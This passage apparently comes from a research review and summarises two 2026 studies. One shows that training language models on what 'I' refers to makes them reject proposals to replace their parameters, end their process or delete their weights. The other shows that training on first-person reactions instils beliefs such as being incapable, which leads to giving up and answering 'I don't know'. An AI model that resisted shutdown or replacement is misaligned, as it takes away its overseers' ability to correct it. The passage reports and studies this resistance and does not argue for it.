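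### Training on what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on statements about what they are. They taught one version of each model that it was its weights, and others that they were the running process, the model family, the objective or a set of preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 questions and answers about what it was and when it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

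The models then had to approve or reject proposals such as replacing their parameters and deleting the old ones. Hao and Ho report that trained models rejected the proposal that would end their own "I" 8 to 52 percentage points more often than untrained models did. The rates for individual models in their appendix don't support that baseline and fit a comparison with models trained on the other four self-conceptions much better. The table gives averages calculated from those rates.

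| Proposal | Untrained models reject | Models trained on another self-conception reject | Models trained to identify with this reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the parameters | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| End the running process | 29% | 7% | 62% |
| Retire the model family | 39% | 58% | 82% |
| Replace the objective | 69% | 62% | 69% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 67% | 91% |

Training on a self-conception raised resistance above the untrained level for the first three proposals but not for the last two. Comparing the trained models with each other is the better test of whether the self-conception's content matters, because it cancels out the effects of fine-tuning itself. In that comparison, the effect is in the expected direction in all five rows. The untrained averages are also shaky, because one of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, declined to answer most of these questions before training.

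Another scenario shows that the models drew on the meaning of what they had learned. It proposed shutting the model down, deleting its weights and handing its work to another system. Models that identified with their weights approved in 74% of cases if the other system was an exact copy, and in 18% if it was unrelated. Models that identified with the running process approved in 11% of cases for an exact copy and 5% for an unrelated system, as one would expect, since that process would end either way.

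The training specified what would count as a model's end but included no instruction to avoid it. Ordinary text is full of characters who resist their own end, so the models had little left to infer. All of these results come from answers to hypothetical questions, with one training run per version, and no model had the means to prevent anything. Hao and Ho also did not put the same self-conceptions into a prompt, so their study can't show whether the effect required training.

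### Training on first-person reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on text that hardly ever stated the belief it was meant to instil. They drew on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. It holds that a belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate reactions, memories, explanations and efforts. GPT-4o wrote short reactions to everyday events, each from one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. At most 1.2% of these replies contained words naming the belief. The researchers trained a separate version of each of ten models for each belief, using about 340 reactions per belief.

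The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offers six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how to explain an event or cope with it, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. A general shift in mood can't explain all of this, because among replies with the same positive or negative tone, the models chose the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

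The models' behaviour on other tasks changed too. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to factual multiple-choice questions. On questions that the "incapable" and "capable" versions both answered correctly without that option, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" version did. In Qwen3-8B, the averages were 20.3% and 3.6%. This is unlikely to be copying, because the phrase occurred in only four of the 343 "incapable" replies.

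Of 17 measures of behaviour, only this one and a reluctance to state one's needs matched the theory's prediction in every set of trained models. Several others, including stated confidence, changed with the positive or negative tone of the belief, regardless of its content. The questionnaire result also depends less on the situations than it first appears. When the researchers adjusted for how probable each reply was after the prompt "Say something" alone, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.

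#### Whose reactions they were

The same sentences had different effects depending on how the training presented them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when they appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 as the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 as entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models.

The thought record was in the first person but had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so the word "I" can't be the most important factor. Whether the model produces the sentence as a reply in its own turn seems to matter more. Self-framing phrases also occur in the model's replies, although the sentences here affected the model through training. The effect of authorship is only partial, since sentences attributed to Sam also changed the model's answers about itself.

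#### Where a prompt did the same

Wu and colleagues also put each belief into the prompt of a model that had not been trained on it, as one sentence, as a short description of a persona, or as that description with example replies. The most effective prompt for each model shifted questionnaire results by 6.7 to 21.4 points. Across four behavioural tasks and four models, a prompt reproduced the effect of training in 14 of the 16 combinations. For two of the tasks, the table shows the difference in percentage points between models that believe themselves incapable and models that believe themselves capable.

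| Model | "I don't know", trained | "I don't know", one-sentence prompt | Giving up on hard problems, trained | Giving up, one-sentence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.8 | +2.6 | +13.0 | +33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +15.8 | +2.2 | +20.9 | +32.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +11.9 | +7.0 | +10.0 | +33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.8 | +8.5 | +10.5 | +21.2 |

An effect counts as "reproduced" if it appeared, even if its size was quite different. A single sentence made all four models give up more readily than training did, but in three of them it had a smaller effect than training on "I don't know" answers. Both failures to reproduce an effect were in Qwen3-8B, one on "I don't know" answers and the other on whether the model stopped trying after being told its answer was wrong.

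A persona prompt and training may partly lead to the same internal state. When the researchers added a direction taken from a trained model to the activations of the untrained one, the largest shift was 30% to 60% of the shift produced by training, depending on the model. But a further analysis of the questionnaire suggests a difference. After the researchers controlled for how similar in meaning the replies were to the training text, the prompted models no longer preferred replies that expressed the particular belief, while the trained models still did. The prompted models may therefore have been choosing replies that resembled the persona, while the trained models may have learned something that depends less on resemblance. This analysis was exploratory, and the persona prompt named some of the patterns that the questionnaire measures.

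The trained effect also persisted when the models changed roles. They had been trained to play an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, and 44% to 88% of the questionnaire shift remained when they had no such prompt or acted as a standard assistant. The researchers wrote the prompted beliefs and placed them where an operator's instructions go. An untrained model that writes "I'm no good at this" in its own reasoning might also give up sooner, but none of these experiments tested that.
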